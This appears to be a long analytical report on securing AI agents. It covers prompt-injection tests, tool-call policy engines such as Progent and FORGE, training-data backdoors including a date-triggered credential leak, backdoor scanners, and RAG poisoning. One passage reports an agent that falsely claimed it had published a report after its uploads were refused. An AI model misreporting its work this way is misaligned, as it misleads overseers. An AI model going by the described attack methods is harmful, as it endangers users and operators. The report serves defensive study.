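Against the stronger coding attacker, the safeguards cut successful attempts by more than three quarters but fully protected only two more scenarios. This reduction would make little difference to an attacker who needs to succeed only once, unless the failed attempts led to detection. Anthropic considers this test unrealistically generous to the attacker, because real attackers seldom know the exact application and they risk discovery with each attempt. That objection is fair for most attackers, but someone who can file unlimited tickets with the online shop could learn a good deal about its agent.

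The browser result comes from a version of Anthropic's Cowork product with its strongest safeguards switched on, so the setup is close to what customers use, but the attacks were not adapted to Fable 5.1. Even for similar attacks, zero failures in 110 scenarios is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 2.7%, by the 3/*n* rule.

### One safeguard weakening another

When Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifier flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. In the stronger coding test, the older model answered about 64% of requests, and every successful injection was in one of its responses. The classifier, which is meant to prevent cybersecurity misuse, was therefore sending requests to a model that was still vulnerable to injection.

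None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. Anthropic attributes the improvement over Fable 5 almost entirely to this difference. But the classifier determined which requests Fable 5.1 answered, and the ones it diverted may have carried the more effective injections, so the result doesn't show that Fable 5.1 would have resisted those too. Testing the model or the classifier alone would not have revealed the problem, and Anthropic is now working on how its classifiers interact.

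### Access to the system and control over the grading

Model developers can run tests that outsiders can't. OpenAI's attacker has access to the browser agent's private reasoning, Anthropic's probe measures its model's internal activity, and all three companies can use what they learn in the next version. A shop that rents the model gets the fixes without doing any work, but it should repeat its own tests because a retrained model may also handle ordinary tickets differently.

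Real traffic is more useful for measuring false alarms than missed attacks. None of the three companies' accounts gives the share of real attacks that succeed, and usage records can't show it if some attacks go unnoticed. Test environments avoid that problem, but the model may behave differently in them. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

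The developer usually also decides what counts as a failure. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired to attack Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards, spent about 74 hours and reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed the records and concluded that one was permitted work and the other ten relied on answers its policy allows. Four of those ten ended in a working exploit, each time with help from a weaker second model. Anthropic expects that less capable models could do the same unaided. It may be right, and it deserves credit for publishing the disagreement, but its statement that it has found no jailbreak of critical severity depends on its own judgment.

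Outside testers catch mistakes. Gray Swan discovered that some results in earlier system cards were mislabelled, because models supposedly running without extended reasoning had been using it. Yet few of these outsiders are fully independent. Developers hire some of them, and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the competition paper with researchers from British and American government institutes. An institute that chose its own attacks, tested the product as sold and published the results without needing the developer's approval would provide better evidence.

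Until then, the most useful figure for a buyer is the share of scenarios that an adaptive attacker can break with the product's safeguards on. The shop should also ask whether it would get those safeguards. Anthropic runs its injection probes in many of its own products, but a company that builds its own agent on a rented model may see results closer to those in the columns without safeguards.

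## Progent and other policy engines that check an agent's tool calls

A company that rents its model cannot retrain it, but it can set rules for what the agent may do and enforce them with a policy engine. An attacker can get past a detector by rewording the attack, but a policy engine checks only the proposed action, regardless of the text that led to it.

### One payment allowed and one refused

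Suppose a bank's agent pays bills for customers under these rules:

- The agent may read the customer's bills and transactions.
- It may send up to $500 at a time to a payee the customer has saved.
- It may never add a payee or change a password.
- The engine refuses every other call.

A customer asks the agent to pay this month's electricity bill. The agent opens the bill and proposes sending $84 to the electricity company. The company is a saved payee and $84 is under the limit, so the engine passes the call to the payment tool.

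The bill also contains planted text, which leads the model to propose sending $300 to a stranger's account. The amount is within the limit, but the account is not a saved payee. No rule allows the call, so the engine blocks it and returns the reason to the agent. This prevents the theft even though nothing in the system detected the planted text.

This works only if the engine takes the list of saved payees from the bank's records. If the engine relied on the agent to identify saved payees, the planted text could influence the answer.

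### How Progent updates its rules

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes an engine of this kind. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids its use, and can set conditions on the arguments, such as a maximum amount or a list of recipients. Progent allows a call only if no "forbid" rule matches it and at least one "allow" rule does. Ordinary code makes this check, so the same call under the same rules always gets the same result.

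One fixed set of rules rarely suits every request, because paying a bill and summarising a month's spending need different tools. Progent therefore has a language model write new rules for each request. At first this model receives only the user's request and the list of tools, so an outsider's text cannot influence it. It can propose changes to the rules as the agent gathers information. After the agent opens the electricity bill, for example, the model might allow payments only to the electricity company. But text planted in the bill could also lead it to allow payments to the stranger.

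Progent deals with this risk by comparing the old and new rules. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, an update from *P* to *P′* takes effect automatically only if

*A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*),

which means that the new policy allows nothing the old one refused. A solver, a program that tests logical formulas, searches for a call that breaks this condition. Suppose an update restricts payments to the electricity company but raises the limit from $500 to $600. A payment of $550 to the company would be newly allowed, so the update counts as an expansion even though it covers fewer payees. Expansions need approval, either from a person or under a setting chosen in advance.

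Only 6% of updates in AgentDojo were expansions, so a reviewer would have had few decisions to make. This helps because people who have to approve everything soon stop reading the requests.

### Progent's results on AgentDojo

With GPT-4o as the agent, Progent cut the attack success rate in AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, quote the corresponding task completion rates from the revised Progent paper. Without attacks, completion fell from 79.4% to 76.3% with Progent, a difference of three of AgentDojo's 97 tasks. Under attack, it rose from 54.0% to 61.3%, presumably because fewer injections distracted the agent from the user's task.

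The solver's comparison of old and new rules did not contribute to the 1.0% attack success rate. To imitate a careless user, Shi, He and colleagues had the system approve every expansion automatically, so the comparison blocked no updates. The attacks failed because the language model wrote good rules. Its initial rules alone reduced the success rate to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion, the rate was zero, but the researchers assumed the reviewer would always reject a malicious address.

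They also left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different but genuine hotel. Progent is not designed to stop attacks that need only the permissions the task itself requires. Leaving them out is reasonable in a test of whether the rules work, but it means the 1.0% is not the share of all injections that would succeed.

### An independent test with a weaker model

Researchers at the security company LaunchSafe repeated part of the experiment in June 2026 and published the results in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, both to run the agent and to write Progent's rules. They used eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo environments and ran each task three times. They tested Progent against standard attacks and against attacks adapted to target the model that updates its rules.

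| Environment | Attack success, no defence | With Progent | With Progent, adapted attack | Tasks completed under attack, no defence | With Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Messaging | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Office work | 0% | 0% | 0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

Progent again stopped most of the attacks, and adapting the attack did not make it more successful on average. LaunchSafe suspects that the changes meant to mislead the rule-writing model also made the injection less persuasive to the agent, so the 2.6% may be due as much to a weak attack as to a strong defence. The researchers wrote one attack by hand, whereas the attackers who broke 12 published defences improved theirs automatically over many attempts. The office environment adds no evidence about security, because the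 agent ignored every injection there even without a defence.

The loss of useful work was much larger than in Progent's own test. The agent completed two-fifths fewer tasks, and each task needed about 15 times as many model calls. The most likely cause is the model that writes the rules, since a weak model that misjudges which tools a task needs will forbid some of them. A company that wants to save money by using a small model to write the rules should first check how many ordinary tasks those rules block.

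### What strict rules cost in useful work

A policy can stop every attack by refusing every action. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes a public contest in which people tried to talk a banking agent into making unauthorised transfers. They succeeded in 74.6% of attempts under a permissive policy and in none of 879 under a strict one. Uchibeke's company, which sells the policy engine, presents this as its main result. The paper describes the strict policy as granting no capabilities and setting a limit of $0, so it would have refused every legitimate transfer too.

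*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) provides a much better measurement. Its engine, FORGE, records which messages and tool outputs could have influenced each action, and its rules can refer to that history. The paper uses FORGE to compare two policies on AgentDojo, again with GPT-4o.

The first is an information-flow policy, which blocks any consequential action once the agent has read untrusted text. Under it, the bank's agent could not pay the electricity company after opening its bill. The second is a provenance policy, which checks whether the user asked for the action and whether its target came from an acceptable source. It could allow the $84 payment, because the customer requested it and the payee was already saved.

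All the configurations in the table include AgentDojo's built-in defence, which repeats the user's request after each batch of tool outputs. The tool filter, another simple defence, uses a language model to read the request and remove the tools that the request does not seem to need.

| Added to the built-in defence | Harmless tasks completed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83.7% | 14.1% |
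| Tool filter | 73.4% | 3.1% |
| FORGE, provenance policy | 62.5% | 0.9% |
| FORGE, information-flow policy | 33.2% | 0.6% |

Agents completed about half as many tasks under the information-flow policy as under the provenance policy, and were hardly any safer. AgentDojo counted some calls as successful attacks even though FORGE had blocked them. Without those calls, the attack success rates were 0.2% for the provenance policy and 0.3% for the information-flow policy, a difference well within the variation between runs.

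Whether the provenance policy is worth using depends on how common attacks are. Suppose one task in 10,000 contains an injection. Over 10,000 tasks, the policy would lose about 2,120 that the agent would otherwise have completed, and prevent 0.132 successful attacks. That is about 16,000 lost tasks for each attack prevented. If a member of staff can finish a lost task for $5, preventing one attack costs about $80,000. If one task in 100 contains an injection, the cost falls to about $800. A bank might pay $80,000 per prevented attack to protect large transfers, but few shops would pay that to prevent a false $40 refund.

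Rules that suit the job can interfere much less with an agent's work. Palumbo and colleagues also translated the written policies of a simulated airline and retailer into FORGE rules, such as who may cancel a booking. They ran three leading models on 164 customer-service tasks. With the rules in place, average success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% for the airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for the retailer. When FORGE blocked a call, it returned the reason, and the agent could often correct its mistake. The tests are good evidence that an agent can still complete a task after a refusal, though they included no attackers and one of the three models did slightly worse on the airline tasks.

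Progent lost far fewer AgentDojo tasks than either FORGE policy, probably because it writes new rules for each request while FORGE's are fixed in advance. But a person can examine fixed rules before anyone uses the agent.

### CaMeL's redesigned agent

CaMeL, a defence published in 2025, changes the agent itself. It derives the plan of tool calls from the user's request and keeps untrusted text from altering it. It also tags each piece of data with its source and the people who may see it, and checks these tags before a tool uses the data. An instruction planted in the electricity bill could change a value the agent reads from the bill, but could not add a second payment to the plan.

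Singh and Srinivasa quote CaMeL's completion rate on AgentDojo as 77%, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. LaunchSafe's paper reports that CaMeL uses 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. CaMeL reduced task completion less than FORGE's policies did, but the two were tested with different models, so it is unclear from these figures which design is better. CaMeL requires a company to rebuild its agent, whereas Progent and FORGE can work with an existing one.

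A plan that outside text cannot change doesn't suit some requests. If a user asks an agent to follow the instructions in an email, or to add a meeting to the calendar if the email contains an invitation, the untrusted text has to influence the agent's actions. CaMeL asks the user to approve such actions, which brings back the problem of people who approve without reading.

### Who writes the rules

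Large organisations already have written policies, but turning them into rules by hand is slow. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) automated this for an agent that handles medical records. A language model translated an 88-rule policy into Cedar, Amazon's open-source language for access rules. A program then checked the result for errors and contradictions, and other models judged whether it matched the original. An earlier team had coded only 23 of the 88 rules by hand. Some of the new Cedar rules came from that team's software because the written policy was not detailed enough.

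Mondl and colleagues then replayed recorded runs through the Cedar rules to see which ones the rules would have blocked. They had 300 ordinary runs for each of three versions of the agent, and about 50 more per version in which the prompts tried to manipulate it. Added together, the results were:

| Recorded runs | Tried to change a record | Blocked by the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 259 | 253 (98%) |
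| Manipulated | 99 | 99 (100%) |

Mondl and colleagues treat the high block rates as evidence that their rules cover more of the policy than the 23 hand-coded ones. That may be true, but their rules hardly distinguished ordinary runs from manipulated ones. Removing the agent's ability to change records would have given almost the same result. The rules also blocked 178 of the 641 ordinary runs that never tried to change a record.

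The replay probably exaggerates the harm to useful work. The two rules that triggered most often require the agent to restate the patient's identity and obtain the user's confirmation before changing a record. A live agent could respond to a refusal by asking for confirmation, which a recorded agent cannot do. The study did not measure how many tasks a live agent would complete under the rules, and a hospital would need that figure before using them.

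Palumbo and colleagues recommend checking that every written requirement has been translated into a rule and that every rule has a written requirement behind it. A policy can pass both checks and still be unworkable. The simplest way to find out is to let the agent attempt a few hundred ordinary tasks under the new rules and have somebody read the refusals.

The default for calls that no rule covers also matters. The medical rules allow anything they do not forbid, so a forgotten rule leaves a gap that nobody may notice until an attacker finds it. Progent blocks anything its rules do not allow, so a forgotten rule stops a legitimate task and somebody complains. For actions that are hard to reverse, wrongly blocking a task is much more tolerable than leaving a gap.

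### Permission for a destination and permission for its content

Many rules limit where an agent can send data. In November 2026, Singh and Srinivasa tested whether that is enough. Their coding agent had to upload status reports to an approved service, and some runs contained injected instructions to include a secret in the upload.

The defense combined a guard, a sandbox and a mediator. The guard, a small policy engine, checked the address of each request. The sandbox, an isolated environment for running the agent's tools, protected certain files and cut off the network. Because cutting off the network also blocked legitimate uploads, the mediator ran outside the sandbox and sent the requests that the guard had approved.

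| Protection | Harmful attack runs, first test | Harmless runs completed | Harmful attack runs, larger test | Harmless runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 12 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Guard | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Sandbox | 0 of 14 | 6 of 8 | 0 of 36 | 12 of 24 |
| Guard, sandbox and mediator | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| The same, with a content check | 0 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 2 of 36 | 24 of 24 |

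The sandbox alone prevented all the harm, but it also blocked every legitimate upload. Adding the mediator allowed the uploads again, but it also allowed the leaks. The mediator was working as designed, because the guard had approved the destination and no rule covered the request's contents.

The content check refused any request that included a complete line from the file of secrets. It stopped every leak in the first test but missed two leaks in the larger one, where the secret did not appear as a complete line. Output filters that look for exact text have the same weakness.

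In a smaller follow-up, Singh and Srinivasa allowed the agent to send only one fixed public message, with or without a code derived from a public file. This rule blocked both attacks, but it also blocked both legitimate uploads because the agent had written a line break in an unexpected way. A version that ignored such differences let both legitimate uploads through and still blocked both attacks. A rule this narrow suits a fixed status message but could not handle a support agent's varied emails.

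After each of the four refusals under the stricter version, the agent wrote that it had published the report. Singh and Srinivasa checked what the receiving service had received and found that the agent had not published it.

The study tested one locally run model on tasks the researchers wrote, with two repeats of each and no adaptive attacker. Its percentages are therefore weak evidence about other agents, and even zero harmful runs in 14 is consistent with a true rate of up to 19%. The main finding depends less on scale, because a single leak to an approved address shows that approving the address does not protect the content.

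*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system that tracks the content instead. Tether runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and records which files it reads and writes. If the agent copies a confidential file into a report, Tether treats the report as confidential too and refuses to upload it, although it would have allowed the same command before the copy. When Tether cannot tell whether data moved from one file to another, it assumes that it did. This avoids missed leaks but causes some false alarms.

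On two collections of coding tasks, Tether blocked every attack within its scope and wrongly blocked 2.3% and 5.0% of harmless runs. The scope excludes attacks that break no data-flow rule, as well as runs involving systems that Tether cannot trace, such as databases. The result is therefore good evidence that Tether applies its rules correctly, but it does not measure the share of all attacks that Tether would stop.

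### Harm within permitted actions

A policy engine can completely prevent an action its rules forbid, however persuasive the injection, as long as every call passes through the engine and the facts it relies on are correct. The first condition is easy to overlook. When Progent runs as a separate program between an existing agent and its tools, it does not check calls to tools built into the agent. FORGE likewise checks only the channels its developers have connected to it.

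The bank's four rules show which attacks would remain.

| Result of the attack | Do the bank's rules prevent it? |
|---|---|
| The agent pays a stranger | Yes |
| The agent changes the customer's password | Yes |
| The agent pays the electricity company $480 for an $84 bill | No, but a rule could compare the payment with the company's own invoice record |
| The agent sends a saved payee ten payments of $500 | No, but a rule could set a daily total |
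| The agent recommends an expensive tariff that the attacker sells | No |
| The agent gives the customer a false summary of the bill | No, because there is no tool call to check |

The middle two rows show gaps in these particular rules that better rules would close. Uchibeke acknowledges the problem of repeated payments, which arose because the contest's engine judged each call separately. A daily spending limit would reduce the loss, but an attacker could still take everything up to that limit.

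The last two rows are harder because the agent's actions may all look normal. With blocked calls excluded, FORGE's remaining attack successes on AgentDojo were all in the text of the agent's final reply. Permitted actions can also leak data that does not appear in them. CaMeL's developers demonstrated two ways to infer private data from how the agent behaved.

Sometimes a harmful call is identical to a legitimate one, as with the online shop's $40 refund for a working kettle. The shop would need evidence from outside the conversation, which it could get, for example, by asking for the kettle back before it pays.

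## Scanning models for backdoors from poisoned training data

The earlier tests cover injections that reach a model while it is running. An attacker can also plant a backdoor months beforehand by publishing documents that a developer later collects as training data. The backdoor's trigger can look harmless, so a detector that searches for instructions may miss it.

### The 250-document experiment

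Researchers used to assume that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, so larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more text. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported evidence against this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions.

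The planted behaviour was to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers measured it by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ log *pᵢ*),

where *N* is the number of tokens and *pᵢ* is the probability of each token given the ones before it. An increase of 50 meant noticeably worse text. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size. With 100 documents, the attack failed.

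| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of tokens in 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned models. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. So if the online shop trains its model on old conversations, it can't count on the genuine ones to dilute an attacker's.

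The backdoor in this experiment only made the model produce gibberish, a simple behaviour that does limited harm. Souly and colleagues did not test whether it survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate test, further clean training slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language. The figure of 250 also does not hold in every case. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) finds that a model's sensitivity to poison depends on both its size and how far its training has progressed.

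### Backdoors that survive later training

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), including several Anthropic researchers, tested a more dangerous behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, a backdoor that made an agent download and run an attacker's program. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. Later training on clean data then turned the models into agents that run commands on a computer.

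When poison made up 0.1% of the original training data, the largest agent did this at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of the requests that contained the trigger. The rate was 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. That 92.7% requires only about an 8% chance per try, but an agent in daily use would give the attacker many tries. The trigger was a company's name in a file path, which would occur naturally on that company's computers. The largest agent's rate was 10.5% when the trigger was instead a rare string that the attacker would have to plant in something the agent reads.

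These backdoors took far more than 250 documents. A poisoning rate of 0.1% meant about 500,000 poisoned documents. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, the largest agent ran the program for 1.4% of requests, a figure from a single training run. The 250-document result therefore does little to show that a few hundred documents could take over an agent, but it is still good evidence that the risk should not be judged by percentages.

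Planted text must also reach the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, simulated this for text that outsiders add to the comment sections of web pages:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.13%.

About 3.4% of pages had comments, 71.9% of the planted comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of the remaining pages passed developers' language and quality filters. At these rates, an attacker would need to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 into the training data. Pages with genuine comments passed the filters only slightly more often, at 7.2%, so the filters offered little protection specific to poison.

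Graf and colleagues also trained models on text that favoured one company over a competitor. Later training on clean conversations removed more of this bias from larger models. The backdoors in Hu and colleagues' study, however, survived better in larger models, so a developer can't rely on later training to remove a backdoor. Clean examples may correct a general opinion more easily than a response to a trigger, because they never contain the trigger.

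### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and its trigger is one particular sequence of three. The chance that a random three-token guess matches it is

(1 / 100,000)³ = 10⁻¹⁵,

or one in a million billion. At a million guesses a second, trying every sequence would take more than 30 years. Prompt scanners such as Garak send known attacks, which would contain the trigger only by coincidence.

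Scores on ordinary tasks don't help detect backdoors either. Before the later training, Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general tests, and the clean model scored 58.3%. On a standard set of command-line tasks, the finished agents never ran the attacker's program.

The real odds of finding a backdoor can be better than the calculation suggests, because many backdoors also respond to part of their trigger. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one very small model, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Some triggers are also conditions that a careful tester might think to try. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda and colleagues (2026) trained agents that behave correctly until the system date reaches 2026, then make an extra tool call that sends out login credentials.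 *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) reports that the agents did this on at least 99.6% of requests with the trigger date and never mentioned it in the visible reply. A tester could expose this backdoor by changing the date, but would have to check the tool calls as well as the replies.

### How Microsoft's scanner recovers a trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, avoid guessing by making the model reveal candidates for the trigger. Their scanner needs no examples of the backdoor and does not retrain the model. It works in four steps:

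1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue. It does this with 510 different settings. Backdoored models have often memorised their poisoned examples and reproduce them, trigger included.
2. It groups similar outputs and collects the fragments of text that recur in the largest group.
3. It splits these fragments into short token sequences, puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts, and scores how the model reacts. It keeps the ten most suspicious sequences.
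4. It adds each of the ten to a larger set of prompts and checks whether the model's behaviour changes sharply.

The score in the third step combines three signs of a trigger:

*L*(*x*) = average over the prompts of [*γA* + *δH* + *ζD*],

where *x* is the candidate sequence and the Greek letters are weights. A low score is suspicious.

*A* measures how much the model uses the candidate when processing the rest of the prompt. It is low for a trigger because a backdoored model tends to process the trigger almost separately. *H* is the entropy, or unpredictability, of the reply. For each new token it is −Σ *p* log *p*, summed over the possible tokens, and it is zero when only one token is possible, so a trigger that always produces the same sentence gives a very low *H*. *D* measures how likely the model is to still give the reply it gave without the candidate. It is also low for a trigger,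 which makes that reply improbable.

The fourth step tests candidate triggers on 24 unrelated questions, to which a normal model gives different answers. If adding a candidate makes the answers nearly identical, the scanner reports a backdoor and the candidate that activated it. When checking for backdoors that make a model write insecure code, the scanner reports one if adding a candidate at least doubles the share of the model's programs that have security flaws.

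### Detection rates

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the trigger made the model repeat a fixed sentence, and the scanner detected 36 (88%). In the other six, the trigger made the model write insecure code, and the scanner found a working trigger in five, though one of these triggers looked nothing like the original. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

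Two other recent methods, BAIT and ICLScan, were also run on most of the fixed-sentence models. BAIT looks for a planted reply by finding tokens that strongly predict one another, then has a language model judge whether the result is suspicious. ICLScan puts examples of a dummy backdoor in the prompt and checks how readily the model copies it. Poisoned models tend to do so more readily, but the tester must know what behaviour to look for.

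| Model | Backdoored versions | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 83% | Unfinished after 24 hours | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

Microsoft's scanner did best on every model, but its developers ran the comparison on backdoors they had planted. Their results for BAIT and ICLScan were worse than those methods' developers had reported. Microsoft's scanner might also do worse in an independent test.

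Zero false alarms in 13 models is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 21%. Even at a rate of 1%, scanning a public library where one model in 1,000 had a backdoor would produce about ten false alarms for every real one. Each alarm comes with a proposed trigger that a person can try, so it is much easier to check than a detector that gives only a score.

The scanner has only been shown to work on a narrow class of backdoors. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says that it works best when the trigger produces a fixed reply and may miss other types. The scanner also needs some knowledge of the planted behaviour, despite the claim that it needs none. Bullwinkel and colleagues used different weights and a different final check for each of the two behaviours they tested. A backdoor that gave subtly bad financial advice, for example, would need its own check.

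The way Bullwinkel and colleagues planted the backdoors probably also made them easier to detect. They trained finished models further, and for the fixed-sentence backdoor, half of the roughly 2,600 training examples contained the trigger, so the model had many chances to memorise it. By contrast, in the October 2025 experiment, even 500 poisoned documents in the smallest dataset, of 6 billion tokens, made up only about 0.014% of the original training data. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test whether a model poisoned that way would also leak its trigger.

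*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a model with a planted backdoor that responds to a topic instead of a fixed string. Only one of 512 free outputs from the model had anything to do with the topic. The paper's scoring method ranked that output second, but the outputs ranked first and third were meaningless strings of numbers. In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, attempts to recover triggers based on meaning worked on simple demonstration models but failed in more realistic settings. *MetaBackdoor* shows that a backdoor need not depend on the content of the input, in which case there is no trigger phrase to recover.

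None of these studies reports finding an unknown malicious backdoor in a model in real use. Bullwinkel and colleagues planted 45 of their 47 backdoors, and the other two were in downloaded models already labelled as backdoored. Malicious backdoors may be rare, or scanners may miss the ones that exist. A scan of several thousand public models, with the cause of each alarm reported, would be better evidence than another test on planted backdoors.

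### Three points of inspection

A developer can inspect the training data before using it, anyone with the model's files can scan the finished model, and the company running an application can monitor its behaviour after deployment.

| Point of inspection | What is visible | What tends to escape |
|---|---|---|
| Training data before use | Every document, including the poisoned ones | Poison that reads like ordinary text |
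| Finished model | Memorised text, and the model's reaction to possible triggers | Triggers that are not fixed phrases; varied harmful behaviour |
| Behaviour in service | Replies and tool calls; also internal activity, for whoever runs the model | Backdoors that have not yet activated; harm within permitted actions |

Filters for training data can tolerate more false alarms than filters for live messages, because discarding 1% of good documents by mistake does a developer little harm. But if 250 poisoned documents are enough for a backdoor and 100 are not, a filter facing 10,000 must catch about 99% of them to be reasonably safe. Hu and colleagues doubt that filters can do this when the poison resembles normal technical writing, and they consider monitoring an agent's actions more practical.

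Monitoring can work even when nobody knows the trigger. Hu and colleagues' agents had to run a particular kind of command to do harm, so a policy engine that allows only approved commands would block it. *SilentCall*'s extra tool call would appear in the usage records. Monitoring is much weaker against a backdoor that only changes what the model writes, for example by making it give a false answer about a product's safety.

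A provider can also monitor a model's internal activity. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites experiments in which simple classifiers used this activity to detect that a backdoor was about to activate. They scored above 99%, where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation. Some were trained without examples of the trigger. The experiments used models with known backdoors, so the classifiers may not score as well on a backdoor planted by an attacker.

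Customers who can access a model only through a paid API cannot see its training data or files, so they cannot use Microsoft's scanner. ICLScan works through prompts, but it requires the tester to guess the planted behaviour and found only 13 of the 36 backdoors in the comparison. Comparing answers from two providers' models could reveal an odd reply, unless both providers had trained on the same poisoned web pages.

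The shop rents its model, so it should put most of its effort into the third point of inspection. It can record every tool call, restrict what the agent may do, and repeat its tests with different dates and customer details. It can also ask the provider which scans it runs and how it checks the sources of its training data, though the shop could not verify the answers. If the shop supplies its own examples for further training, it can inspect them and should leave out conversations with suspicious accounts.

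### Poisoned documents added after release

Many applications use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search tool finds documents related to a question and passes them to the model. An attacker who can add a document to the knowledge base these documents come from can poison the model's answers without changing the model. The attack can begin long after release, and it works only while the search tool keeps finding the poisoned documents.

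Zou and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, needed only five poisoned texts per question, in a collection of about 2.7 million, to make the model give the attacker's chosen answer 97% of the time. The simplest defences now catch that attack, but newer attacks evade them. Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *CamoDocs*, tested better-disguised documents against seven defences. On average across the defences, the attack succeeded 61.8% of the time with GPT-5.4-mini and 55.1% with Claude Haiku 4.5.

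The strongest of the seven defences, TrustRAG, worked partly by discarding documents. On questions about invented events, which a model can answer only from the documents, it discarded 91% of what the search tool found. Correct answers fell from 29.1% to 5.8% even without an attack. The shop's agent would be in a similar position, since no model can answer questions about the shop's returns policy from its original training.

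*RevPRAG* takes a different approach and examines the model's internal activity. Tan, Luan and colleagues (2024), in *RevPRAG*, recorded this activity at the last token of the input, just before the model answers. They then trained a small neural network to place similar cases close together by minimising

*L* = max(*d*(*a*, *s*) − *d*(*a*, *o*) + *m*, 0),

where *d* is the distance between two cases, *a* is a reference case, *s* is a case of the same kind (both correct or both poisoned), *o* is a case of the other kind, and *m* is a safety margin. The loss is zero once the other kind is farther away than the same kind by at least *m*. To classify a new answer, *RevPRAG* finds the closest of about 100 labelled examples and copies its label.

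Across three sets of questions and five models, the true-positive rate ranged from 97.0% to 99.9% and the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 7.0%. For Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters on one set, the rates were 97.3% and 1.7%. At those rates, if one answer in 1,000 were poisoned, about 1 alarm in 18 would be real. That is tolerable if the application responds to alarms by checking the answer against another source, but not if an employee has to handle each one.

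These are good results, but the five models are old and small, and the tests compared only correct answers with successfully poisoned ones. In ordinary use, a model also gives wrong answers because a document is out of date or the model misread it. Tan and colleagues' false-positive rate doesn't show how *RevPRAG* would label those. Jung and colleagues did not include *RevPRAG* among the seven defences they tested, so how well it works against their attack is also unknown. Like Microsoft's scanner, *RevPRAG* needs access to the model's internals. A provider could offer it as a service, but a customer with only remote access to the model could not run it.

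The shop could run Jiao, Wei and colleagues' *GuardRAG* (2026) itself, because it examines only the documents. It is designed for several poisoned documents that support the same false answer, and it looks for groups of documents that are unusually alike. Each group gets a score:

*S* = *r* × log(*n* + 1) × 1/*σ*,

where *r* is the group's relevance to the question, *n* is the number of documents in it, and *σ* is the average distance of its documents from the group's centre. *GuardRAG* removes the highest-scoring group of three or more. Against three published attacks, it removed between 87% and 100% of the poisoned documents and up to 10% of the clean ones.

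The rule ignores groups of one or two documents, so a single convincing document would pass. It could also remove accurate documents. If three pages of the shop's help site state the correct returns period in similar words, they may form the most suspicious group.

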